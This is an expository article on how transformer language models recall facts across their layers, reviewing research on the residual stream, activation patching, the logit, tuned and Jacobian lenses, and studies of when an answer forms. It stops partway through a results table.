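# How factual associations are refined across the layers of a deep network

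## How a transformer stores and recalls a fact

A large language model is a neural network that, given some text, assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Most current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. The layers share a design but differ in their weights, which are numbers set during training and fixed while the model is in use. Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", a competent model gives "Italy" the highest probability. The prompt doesn't mention Italy, so the link between the building and the country must come from the weights. Researchers call the process of retrieving this link factual recall. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) uses this prompt as its opening example. It is a useful example because it is short and has one right answer and several plausible wrong answers, such as Rome or Spain.

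### From text to scores

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in GPT-2). A long or rare name may take several tokens. A lookup table called the embedding then turns each token into a vector, which is a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and many thousands in a large one. The model keeps one vector per token, and each layer changes that vector only by adding to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and layers affect one another only through what they add to it.

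A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron). In the notation of Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, the residual stream $h_l$ that enters layer $l$ leaves it as

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l$$

where $a_l$ is the output of attention and $m_l$ the output of the MLP, which takes $h_l + a_l$ as its input. Both parts rescale their input to a standard size first.

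Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between tokens. It consists of many heads that run in parallel. For the token at position $i$, a head computes a weight $A_{ij}$ for every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and these weights sum to one. The head then adds $\sum_j A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$ to the stream at position $i$, where $x_j$ is the rescaled vector at position $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices that belong to that head. Because $j$ is never greater than $i$, a head never copies information from later positions.

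The MLP works on one position at a time. One matrix expands the vector, typically to four times its length. A nonlinear function then suppresses some of the resulting numbers, and a second matrix returns the vector to its original length.

After the last layer, $L$, the model multiplies the rescaled final vector by an output matrix, a step known as unembedding:

$$\text{logits} = \text{Norm}(h_L)\,W^{out}$$

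This gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit of "Italy" is 3 above that of "Spain", "Italy" is about 20 times as probable.

Because every layer only adds, the final vector is the embedding plus everything that all the layers wrote:

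$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_l (a_l + m_l)$$

Apart from the rescaling, each logit is therefore also a sum, with one term per component. Five components that each raise the lead of "Italy" over "Spain" by 0.6 together produce that factor of 20. The terms are not independent, however, because what a late layer adds depends on what the earlier layers put into the stream. Removing one term therefore usually changes others.

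### The parts of a fact and the two positions that matter

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and attribute, such as (the Colosseum, is in the country of, Italy). Some papers call the attribute the object. The prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the model must supply the attribute. Chughtai and colleagues define two sets for each triple. One contains the subject's attributes under any relation, such as Rome and Italy for the Colosseum. The other contains the attributes that the relation gives for any subject, which here are the names of countries. The right answer is in both sets, and most of the plausible wrong answers are in one or the other.

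Recall depends mainly on two positions in the prompt. One is the last token of the subject, which is the first place where the model can combine the whole name. Information flows only forwards, so the vectors at this position are the same whether "The Colosseum" is followed by "is in the country of" or "was completed in the year". The model cannot yet single out the country, so anything it adds about the Colosseum has to be usable for whatever question follows. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, found that early and middle layers add many attributes at this position, a stage they call enrichment. When they converted GPT-2's vector for "Iron Man" at layer 40 of 48 into token scores, the highest-scoring tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark".

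The other important position is the last token of the prompt, "of", because the model computes its next-token scores from the vector there. That vector starts as the embedding of a preposition, so any information it gains about countries or the Colosseum must arrive through attention or come from the weights of the layers above it.

The argument about the subject position holds strictly only when the subject comes before the relation. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the model has already read the relation when it processes the name. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) compared the two orders in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* and found no strong trend, but few of their prompts put the subject first.

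### Facts in the weights and facts in a run

"The model contains the fact that the Colosseum is in Italy" can mean two things. It can mean that the model's weights will produce "Italy" when given the right prompt, which is true even when the model is idle. Or it can mean that during a run on a particular prompt, some vector in the model carries information about Italy. In *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, Beckmann (2026) compares the first to what philosophers call a dispositional belief, which is a standing readiness, and the second to an occurrent belief, which is an active state.

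How can a grid of numbers hold a fact at all? *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) offers the simplest imaginable case. Suppose one neuron in an MLP becomes active for the Golden Gate Bridge and one output stands for "in San Francisco". A single large weight between them then encodes the fact. Real models seldom line up so neatly with single neurons, and an older idea, linear associative memory, gives a better guide. Kowshik and Feucht (2024), in *Factual Association*, set out the arithmetic. Let a vector $k_i$ (the key) stand for a subject and $v_i$ (the value) for what the model should recall about it. Add up the outer products of all the pairs:

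$$M = \sum_i v_i k_i^T$$

If the keys have length one and are at right angles to each other, then $M k_j = v_j$ exactly, so multiplying the matrix by a subject's key returns its value. If the keys overlap, the output is $v_j$ plus a little of every other value, in proportion to how much that value's key overlaps with $k_j$. A matrix can hold more pairs than it has dimensions only if the keys overlap. Each pair is spread across the matrix's entries, and changing the output for one key slightly changes the output for all similar keys.

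A stored fact becomes active through factual injection, which occurs when a component writes information about the fact into the residual stream during a run. The term does not refer to a researcher's edits. For example, an MLP injects a fact when it adds a vector pointing towards "Italy" at the token "Colosseum", and a head injects it again when it later adds "Italy" at "of". An injection does not establish where the fact is stored, because the head may only be passing on what an earlier MLP supplied. The head may also be contributing information of its own, since Geva and colleagues found that heads often encode links between subjects and attributes in their weights.

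### Three claims and what would count against them

The first claim, narrowing, is that many plausible candidates give way to one over successive layers. For the Colosseum, this would mean that Rome, Italy, gladiators and various countries all score fairly well in the middle layers, and that only Italy does in the final layer. The claim would be doubtful if the answer jumped from a low rank to first place at a single layer, or if the early candidates had nothing to do with the Colosseum. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) gives some reason to suspect the latter. It reports that early layers promote tokens that are simply frequent in text, as statistical guesses, and that later layers replace them once more context is available. If a ranking goes from common words to "Italy" in this way, the model has not narrowed down an initial set of associations.

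Distributed injection is the claim that many components, spread over layers, write the fact. It would count against this claim if, for most facts tested, removing a small, identifiable set of components destroyed the fact and restoring that set alone brought it back. Redundancy makes this harder to test. If two separate sets of components can each produce "Italy", removing one may change nothing, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that it has no role. Restoring one may be enough to recover the answer, and the experimenter might then wrongly conclude that the fact is stored only there. Hochman and colleagues found an alternative set of sufficient layers for about four facts in five in both of the models they tested. They add that it remains unclear whether the models use these alternatives without intervention.

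The last claim is that all this makes the flow of factual information hard to control precisely. A counterexample would be a method that makes the model place the Colosseum in Spain however the prompt is worded, doesn't change its answer that the Leaning Tower of Pisa is in Italy, and works as well on the next thousand facts. The claim needs its own evidence because it does not follow from distributed injection. Even if twenty components write a fact, it may still have to pass through one bottleneck, such as the subject's last token, and an intervention there might control it well. Hochman and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why researchers can change a fact by editing layers where it does not seem to reside. The edit may affect a stage that the computation has to go through.

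### Rival pictures of recall

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) proposed that MLPs in the middle layers take in an encoding of the subject at its last token and output memorised properties of it, which attention in higher layers then copies to the end of the prompt. In their hypothesis, the outputs of several middle layers add up, and they conjectured that any one of those layers could hold any fact. Their paper is usually cited for a simpler picture, in which the model looks a fact up once in a local store. Hochman and colleagues call the cruder version, in which each fact sits in particular MLP layers, "simplistic and misleading".

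Geva and colleagues describe a pipeline instead. Early layers enrich the subject, then information about the relation reaches the last token, and then attention heads use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the enriched subject. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a version of this pipeline as the standard account. Later work also supports the order of events. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) found that relation information starts to control the output at the last token 10 to 16 tested layers before subject information does, a gap of 31 to 44% of the network's depth. But evidence about order doesn't show whether each stage depends on one component or many.

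Chughtai and colleagues view recall as a sum of many contributions, most too weak or unspecific to give the answer alone. Some heads raise the scores of the Colosseum's attributes, such as Italy and Rome, almost regardless of the question. Other heads, and the MLPs at the last token, raise the scores of country names regardless of the subject. Italy gains from both groups and ends up with the highest total. If this is right, no component has to select the answer. Narrowing would be largely a by-product of addition, with one candidate pulling ahead while the others keep their scores.

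These descriptions can be true of different parts of the same process. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied prompts in which a year determines the right attribute, such as who held an office. In four open-weight models, the year influenced the answer by two routes, one through the subject's last token and one directly to the end of the prompt. The first route looks much like a pipeline, but the contributions of the two routes are additive, and the models use both for most prompts.

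### Methods and test prompts

Researchers study these questions in three main ways. They can read a state by converting a vector from the middle of the network into token scores, most simply with the logit lens. This shows what information is present but not whether the model uses it. They can also replace a state and observe how the output changes. Finally, they can change the weights so that the model outputs a different fact, which is called knowledge editing.

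Replacing a state with one from another run is called activation patching. Meng and colleagues used a version with three runs. In the clean run, the model gets the prompt and answers correctly. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which usually spoils the answer. In the last run, they keep the noise but restore a single internal state to its clean value, and measure how much of the lost probability returns. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector, at layer 15 of the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of those points. This large effect from a single vector helped popularize the idea of a local store. But the residual stream at layer 15 contains everything that the layers below have written at that position,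 so the result locates the information at a token and a depth but gives much less evidence about how many components put it there.

Many of these experiments draw their prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records that Meng and colleagues built for testing edits. Each record pairs a true fact with a false alternative to which the model initially assigns a low probability. It also includes two rewordings of the prompt and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects that share the original attribute, which an edit should leave unchanged. Studies of recall mostly use the true facts, and keep only those the model answers correctly, because researchers can't trace the recall of a fact that a model fails to recall. Geva and colleagues kept about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 and GPT-J. Hochman and colleagues kept 2,000 each for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and required the answer to be a single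 token. The evidence therefore mostly concerns short statements with brief answers that the model already gets right. Recall may work differently for facts that a model recalls only sometimes, or only in some wordings.

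## Reading the prediction at each layer

One way to test whether the model narrows its candidate answers across layers is to take the vector from a middle layer and work out what the model would predict if it stopped there. The result is meaningful only if the middle vector is a rough version of the final one. That idea came from work on image classifiers, before large language models existed.

### Iterative inference in image networks

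A residual network, or ResNet, is an image classifier in which each block of layers adds its output to a running vector, as the layers of a transformer do. Removing almost any one layer from a trained ResNet reduces its accuracy only a little. VGG is an older design without additive connections, and removing any one layer from a 15-layer version raises its error to about 90% on a task with ten classes, which is chance level. The VGG result fits the traditional view of deep learning, in which every layer builds a new description from the one below, going from edges to shapes to objects. The ResNet result doesn't fit, because on that view removing a layer would give the next layer a kind of input it never received in training.

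Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, explained the difference by proposing that successive blocks estimate the same features, each improving on the estimate it receives. If $A_i$ is the value that feature $i$ finally reaches and $a_i^k$ is its value after block $k$, the early estimates may be noisy but should be right on average:

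$$\mathbb{E}[a_i^k - A_i] = 0$$

The test used 5,000 images and a 50-layer ResNet. The average error was close to zero in the first three of the network's four stages, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block within each stage. The fourth stage seemed to underestimate the final values.

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, put the idea in a form that covers any network with additive connections. Let $L(h)$ be the loss, or error, that results from applying the final classifier directly to the vector $h$. If a block adds a small vector $F(h)$, then approximately

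$$L(h + F(h)) \approx L(h) + F(h)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}$$

The gradient $\partial L/\partial h$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a block lowers the loss when its output $F(h)$ points at least partly the other way. The final loss is approximately the starting loss plus the sum of the dot products $F(h) \cdot \partial L/\partial h$ over all blocks. Training lowers the final loss, so it pushes this sum below zero.

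For a language model, the loss $L$ is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct next token. Its gradient with respect to the logits is $p_v$ for each wrong token $v$ and $p_v - 1$ for the correct token. A step against this gradient raises the logit of the correct token, "Italy", and lowers the logit of each wrong token in proportion to its current probability. If "Rome" has probability 0.3 and "Spain" has 0.03, the logit of "Rome" falls ten times as much. Layers that took such steps would narrow the prediction.

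The argument doesn't show that every block lowers the loss. It constrains only the sum, so one block may raise the loss if others lower it enough to compensate, and it doesn't hold when $F(h)$ is large. It also covers only a block's immediate effect on the prediction, while much of what a layer writes may be useful only to later layers. For example, enrichment that adds "Italy" at the last token of "Colosseum" doesn't help predict the next word, "is". It helps only once attention carries the information to the later token "of".

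Measurements partly support the argument. In ResNets trained on small images, Jastrzębski and colleagues found that the product was negative on average for every block, most clearly for the later ones. In some of their networks, though, the first blocks added vectors up to twice as long as the one they received, which is too large a change for the approximation to hold. They concluded that early blocks tend to build new descriptions and later blocks tend to refine them.

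Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, repeated the measurement on Pythia 6.9B, an open language model with 32 layers. They measured the cosine between update and gradient, which is −1 for opposite directions and 0 for vectors at right angles. In every layer it was negative at least 95% of the time, which means the update usually nudged the prediction the right way. Its magnitude never exceeded 0.05, but chance would give much smaller values in a space of over eight million dimensions, where 95% of random pairs had cosines above −0.0006. Even at a magnitude of 0.05, only 0.25% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient, so nearly everything a layer writes does something other than nudge the prediction that way.

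The hypothesis is still widely used. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) lists self-repair, in which later layers compensate for errors or damage in earlier ones, as further support for it. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) run a chosen range of a trained model's layers several times to prolong the refinement.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

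Computing $L(h)$ already involves applying the final classifier to an earlier vector. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, did this with GPT-2 and called the method the logit lens:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = \text{Norm}(h_l)\,W^{out}$$

Reading the prediction at a layer means applying the model's ordinary last step there, with the contributions of all the remaining layers set to zero. In the largest GPT-2, some very early layers gave nonsense. Later layers gave words of the right part of speech or register, then better guesses, which were often close to the final distribution well before the last layer. For the text "GPT-3, an", the early candidates for the next word included "enormous" and "massive". The input token nearly disappeared from the readouts after the first layer, and a few answers appeared only in the last layers.

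This method need not work, because a layer could rotate the whole vector, which would preserve all its information but make every later readout meaningless. According to nostalgebraist, additive connections make it easy for a vector to pass through a layer unchanged, so the coordinates stay the same unless something favours a change. In several models they evidently do change. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M the logit lens often returned the input token itself in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B it systematically favoured some words over others. They measured this bias with the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. The lens's probabilities, averaged over many texts, differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, a small Pythia model was within 0.0068 bits of one about 75 times its size.

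Their remedy, the tuned lens, first translates the vector into the coordinates of the last layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

The matrix $A_l$ corrects for the change of coordinates, and the vector $b_l$ stands in for what the later layers add on average. Each layer has its own pair. Training leaves the model untouched and adjusts the pair to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q_l)\right],\qquad D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q_l)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q_l(v)}$$

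where $p$ is the model's final distribution and $q_l$ is the distribution that the lens gives at layer $l$. Because the target is the model's own output and not the correct next word, the lens gains nothing from learning facts that the model lacks. It does gain from forecasting. Suppose the vector at "of" carried only the information that the sentence concerns ancient Roman buildings. A trained map could turn that into a high score for "Italy" several layers before the model itself does so. A high score therefore shows that a simple map can predict "Italy" from the vector, which is a weaker claim than that the model has arrived at "Italy".

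To check whether the lens relies on the same information as the model, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the residual stream whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed those directions from the running model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. In a smaller Pythia, altering the residual stream vector also shifted the two outputs in similar ways, and the similarity was greater in later layers. These tests support the lens in general, but they used general text and did not test factual recall in particular.

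### Measuring narrowing

Researchers summarise the readouts with a few numbers. The rank of the final answer is its place in the list of candidates at a given layer. Entropy, $H = -\sum_v q(v)\log_2 q(v)$, measures how widely the probability is spread, and $2^H$ is the number of equally likely candidates that would give the same spread. Overlap is the share of the final top candidates that are already among the top candidates at an earlier layer. The following figures are invented, for a model with three layers and a vocabulary of five tokens:

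| Layer | Italy | Rome | Spain | Greece | the | Rank of "Italy" | Entropy (bits) | Overlap with final top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 5 | 2.15 | 1 of 3 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 2 | 2.15 | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.88 | 3 of 3 |

Between layers 1 and 2, "Italy" rises three ranks as place names replace a common word, but the entropy doesn't change. Between layers 2 and 3, "Italy" rises only one rank, but the effective number of candidates falls from 4.4 to 1.8, so only this second step narrows the prediction. "Italy" could also rise in rank if a model went from confidently predicting "the" to confidently predicting "Italy", without ever having a wide range of candidates. Showing that a model narrows its prediction therefore requires a fall in entropy as well as a rise in rank, and a check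 of what the early candidates were.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that predictions are usually diffuse in early layers and narrow progressively in later ones. Some of the early spread may come from the tuned lens used to read the predictions. When the lens can extract little information from a vector, its best prediction spreads probability across many tokens. This produces high entropy whether or not the model itself represents many candidates.

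### Common words first

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, first posted in 2025 and revised in March 2026, is the most detailed study of these trajectories. The researchers applied tuned lenses to GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B as the models continued Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. They sorted each model's vocabulary into four groups by frequency. The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of all text, the next 90 another 16 to 20%, the next 900 a similar share, and the remaining tens of thousands 35 to 40%.

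At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the top candidate was one of the ten most common tokens in more than 75% of cases, compared with about a third at the last layer. The rarest group of tokens supplied only about 10% of top candidates in early layers and roughly four times that share at the end. The researchers also computed a flip rate, the share of top candidates at a given layer that differ from the final prediction. About 80% of the first layer's common-word candidates flipped, as did nearly all of its rare ones. The researchers call this pattern "guess-then-refine", but a high flip rate is weak evidence of refinement because a readout with no information about the context would also be wrong most of the time.

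The test for facts used questions from the MQuAKE dataset that had one-token answers and that the model answered correctly, about 1,400 for Pythia and 1,900 for Llama 3. The measure was the first layer at which the correct token became the top prediction. Both models have 32 layers.

| Token | Pythia 6.9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner such as "the", in ordinary text | about layer 5 | about layer 5 |
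| One-token answer to a factual question | about layer 15 | about layer 20 |
| First token of a longer answer | about layer 25 | about layer 25 |

Within a three-token answer such as "New York City", the first, second and third tokens emerged in Pythia at about layers 27, 20 and 12. "York" is easy to predict once "New" is in the text, but it is less clear why the first token emerges so late. The researchers suggest that the model has to anticipate the rest of the name, but facts with long answers may also differ from those with short answers in other ways, such as being rarer. The difference also disappeared when the models recalled a wrong fact.

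Belrose and colleagues had also found that harder questions, meaning those that Pythia 12B took longer to learn, tended to take more layers to answer. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the layer at which the model's top answer stopped changing with the point in training at which the model had settled on that answer. The two correlated positively on all eleven tasks, with coefficients from 0.16 to 0.66.

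The depth study backs up its figures with early exiting, which takes the top token at a middle layer as the output and checks whether it matches the final one. At layer 10, matches were almost twice as common for function words and punctuation as for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Later tokens of a fact also matched at much earlier layers than its first token. Because the same tuned lens decodes these predictions, this is a consistency check and not independent evidence.

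In an experiment without the lens, the researchers took the vector at the last position while a model was classifying a text as positive or negative, and patched it into a run on an exam question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they patched the vector into early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched it into later ones. The switch came at about the layer where the lens first showed all the valid options at the top of the list, except in Llama 3 8B. So in these tasks the model seems to identify the valid answers first and then select one. This is the clearest example of narrowing in the study, but the prompts included worked examples that showed what kind of answer to give, whereas a factual prompt such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" doesn't list the possible countries.

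Could the common words be an artefact of the lens? A tuned lens that extracts nothing from a vector can still fall back on $b_l$ and return the average distribution of the model's output, with frequent words on top. The logit lens, which has no such fallback, gives the opposite result, with rare tokens dominating the early layers. The researchers put this down to the logit lens's known failure at early layers. They make three arguments for their own instrument:

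- The tuned lens gives common words the same average probability in early layers as the model does at the end, so it doesn't inflate them. But a lens that ignored the context entirely would pass this test too.
- The same training objective applies at every layer, yet common words dominate only in early ones. This isn't decisive either, because a lens needs its fallback only where the vector has little to offer.
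- They retrained the lens with the weight of "the" in the objective cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top candidate in early layers, far ahead of other tokens with a similar training weight.

The retraining is the best of the three, because a fallback learned from word frequency should have stopped producing "the" when that word's weight was reduced. But it covers only one word, and the published example comes from only one model.

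Even taken at face value, the result supports the refinement of a prediction more directly than it supports narrowing among facts, because "the" and "of" are not associations of the Colosseum. Enrichment produces a wide set of loosely related attributes at the subject's last token, but the prediction changes at a different position, so the two don't form a single list that shrinks.

Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling LLMs*, tried to decode the vectors into facts instead of next tokens. They had Llama 2 judge 1,400 short claims, added up the vectors of each claim's main words at a given layer, and inserted the sum into a second prompt that made the model write out the facts behind its verdict. Vectors from early layers led to statements about individual words, while those from later layers led to facts about the whole claim. This resembles a progression from loose associations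 to relevant facts, but the inserted vector passes through the entire model again, so some of the facts may come from the second run and not from the layer under study.

### The order in which candidates settle

Tracking the rank of the model's final prediction reveals little about the other candidates. In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) tracked the top five tokens. They defined the $k$-th saturation layer as the layer after which the token in place $k$ no longer changes, and located it with the logit lens for 60,000 tokens of news text in GPT-2 XL. In one of their examples, "toy" was fixed in first place from layer 44, "ball" in second from layer 45 and "ribbon" in third from layer 46. On average, the places also settled in order from first to last, though the agreement with this order was only moderate.

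The model's top prediction is fixed while the lower-ranked ones are still changing places. This doesn't look like elimination, which would tend to rule out weak candidates early and choose the top one last. The late changes seem to carry some information. When the model's first choice was wrong, its second choice was right 32% of the time if that choice had settled at least seven layers before the end, and 17% of the time if it was decided only in the last layer.

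Lioubashevski and colleagues propose that the model works through separate tasks, first determining the top token, then the second, and so on. They present this as a challenge to iterative inference because the transitions are sharp. A simple classifier could identify which of five tasks the model was on from a vector with 91% accuracy, compared with 20% for chance. They could also trigger the first transition by taking a vector from one position after its top token had settled and inserting it at an earlier layer of another position with the same predicted word. The top token at the second position was then usually fixed from that layer on. Vectors taken before the top token had settled almost never had this effect.

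The intervention's result would follow even if no switch existed, because a vector from after the settling point already ranks the shared word first and one from before it usually doesn't. In an untrained GPT-2 XL, the top tokens also tended to settle in order, down to fourth place, and the classifier again did far better than chance. That model has learned no facts, so at least part of the ordering must come from the architecture or from the way rankings behave when a vector changes by small additions, and that part can't count as evidence about recall.

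### From readout to mechanism

Most of these results depend on readouts that improve with depth, which would happen in almost any layered network. For example, an image classifier might detect lines, then curves, then eyes, then faces. A probe trained on each layer to predict "person" will do better with curves than with lines, and better still with eyes. But the layers before the last need not contain a guess about the class, only parts that the next layer combines into something more useful. Because the tuned lens learns a separate translation for each layer, its rising accuracy is as consistent with this kind of feature building as with a guess that the network refines from layer to layer.

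A better test is to apply one lens to several layers. If a prediction exists in a common format and each layer updates it, a lens trained on layer 10 should also work at layer 14. Belrose and colleagues measured how much the error grew when they moved a lens to another layer of Pythia 12B. The increase was modest between nearby layers. It was larger between layers whose vectors had different statistical profiles, and these differences grow with distance. This is evidence that neighbouring layers share a format, which doesn't follow from the line-and-curve picture.

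But additive connections alone would produce some transfer. If layer 11 adds a short vector unrelated to the prediction, the lens for layer 10 will still decode the old content almost unchanged. If the network kept a running guess in a fixed format, the old lens should do better at the later layer, because the guess there is better. Belrose and colleagues instead describe a small loss. The format evidently drifts while the content improves, and their data don't separate the two effects. The alignment with the gradient helps separate them, since it shows that a small part of each layer's update improves the prediction in one fixed set of coordinates.

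There is also the question of whether the contents of a middle layer are predictions at all. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never rank first anywhere. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, give examples, using a newer method that they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer they compute the average effect of a small change in the vector on the final vectors at the same and later positions:

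$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right],\qquad t' \ge t$$

The Jacobian lens applies the logit lens to $J_l h_l$. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) notes that the logit lens uses a fixed map, the tuned lens a trained one, and the Jacobian lens one derived from the model. Because the Jacobian lens's map is not trained to predict the output, it avoids one concern about the tuned lens.

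Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect. As it counted, their method read words such as "halfway", "done" and "thoughts" from the middle layers, and the token the model was about to produce only from the last few. Roughly the first third of the layers gave mostly noise. The method is designed to look beyond the next token, which makes such findings more likely, but a version restricted to the current position gave similar results. The method may not work on every model, as the forum post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* indicates.

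Wang and Reid report a case similar to the Colosseum example. They gave Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers, the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". "Italy" doesn't appear in the prompt, yet the Jacobian lens recovered it from a layer 39 layers before the end. At that distance, the lens's top token matched the model's final output only 2% of the time. "Italy" is an intermediate step toward the currency, not a rival candidate for the answer. Counting it as an early guess would make the model appear to be narrowing down candidate answers when it was doing something more like a chain of lookups.

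They also examined Ouro-2.6B, which passes its vectors through the same 48 layers four times and whose training rewards a correct prediction at the end of each pass. At the ends of the first three passes, the plain logit lens agreed with the final top token in up to 92% of cases. One layer before the end of the last pass, agreement was only 71%. The high agreement at the ends of passes came from the training signal, which an ordinary transformer receives only at its last layer.

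## Whether the answer forms gradually or at one layer

Lens readouts improve over many layers on average, but several studies from 2026 report that the answer appears late or abruptly, at points ranging from just under halfway through the network to the last layer. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies define the appearance of an answer differently.

### Vectors that gather by answer

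Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, used a method that doesn't depend on a lens. Rana put 2,256 factual questions to four open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The answers recur, because they all come from a set of 62 countries, cities, languages and sports. At each layer, Rana took the vector at the last token of the prompt and averaged it over all the training questions to which the model gave the same answer. This average is the answer centroid:

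$$c_a^l = \frac{1}{|Q_a|}\sum_{q\in Q_a} z_q^l$$

Here $Q_a$ is the set of training questions that the model answers with $a$, and $z_q^l$ is the vector for question $q$ at layer $l$, rescaled so that a few directions don't dominate the distances. The centroid for "Italy" might come from questions about the citizenship of Italians. If the model also answers "Italy" when asked about the Colosseum, that question's vector should end up near the same centroid.

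Readability is the share of test questions whose vector lies closer to the centroid of the model's own answer, $\hat a_q$, than to that of any other answer of the same kind:

$$R_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_q \mathbb{1}\left[\arg\min_a \|z_q^l - c_a^l\| = \hat a_q\right]$$

Rana defines the onset layer as the first layer where readability is at least halfway from chance to its peak. In every model, readability jumped at a single layer, between 47% and 71% of the way through the network. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, it rose from 32% to 71% at layer 15. A country's centroid learned from questions about citizenship also identified that country in questions about towns and films, so the vectors weren't grouping only by the type of question.

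The answer continues to form after the onset layer. For countries, cities and languages, readability reached 89 to 94% by 90% of the way through the network, so many of Llama's questions joined their centroid after the jump. The jump was much smaller for sports. Rana also measured tightness, which is the distance between different answers divided by the spread among questions with the same answer, and found that it kept rising for about ten layers after the onset.

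The two measures differ partly because readability is all or nothing. Even a vector that drifts steadily towards the "Italy" centroid becomes closer to it than to "Spain" at one particular layer, so a jump in a single question would be weak evidence of a sudden event. The fact that so many questions cross that boundary at the same layer is stronger evidence. Steady drift would have to bring them all to the boundary at once, so a burst of new information at layer 15 would be a simpler explanation.

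To test whether the model uses the centroids, Rana took questions the model answered wrongly, subtracted the wrong answer's centroid from the right answer's, and added the difference to the vector. Rana did this only once, at the last token of the prompt, then let the model continue as usual. When the change was made late in the network, the model switched to the right answer in 83 to 97% of cases, compared with 2 to 4% for random changes of the same length. Before the onset, changes of the same length almost never worked.

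The successful moves in late layers show that a vector's place among the centroids affects the answer. The early failures are harder to interpret. Attention in later layers may bring back the original answer and override the change, but Rana did not test this possibility. The early centroids may also be poor guides, because the vectors they average contain only a weak trace of the answer. Rana tried the moves at only seven depths, between 20% and 90%, so the results can't show whether moves start to work at the onset layer or somewhat later.

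Rana's near misses, which are questions that a model answers wrongly but gets right when it can choose from four options, bear on narrowing. At the onset layer, the right answer's centroid had a median rank of 1 to 2 for near misses, depending on the model, and 4 to 8 for questions that the model got wrong in both formats. So for near misses, the right answer often ranks near the top as soon as any answer becomes readable. Its rank in the final output separated the two groups about equally well, which suggests that the later layers don't discard it.

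### Choosing a letter

Multiple-choice questions make it easier to look for a sudden decision, because the candidates are known in advance. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, applied the logit lens at the position where the model gives its answer and ranked the four option letters at every layer. Let $\bar r_l$ be the average rank at layer $l$ of the letter that the model finally outputs. The hard decision layer is the one at which this rank improves most:

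$$l_{HDL} = \arg\max_l\,\left[\bar r_{l-1} - \bar r_l\right]$$

They tested four models on 100 questions from each of four datasets. These are the results for CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions:

| Model | Hard decision layer | Average rank, one layer before and at the layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 25 of 36 | 2.42 to 1.01 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
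| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 2.54 to 1.52 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 20 of 32 | 1.97 to 1.36 | 45% | 68% | 76% |
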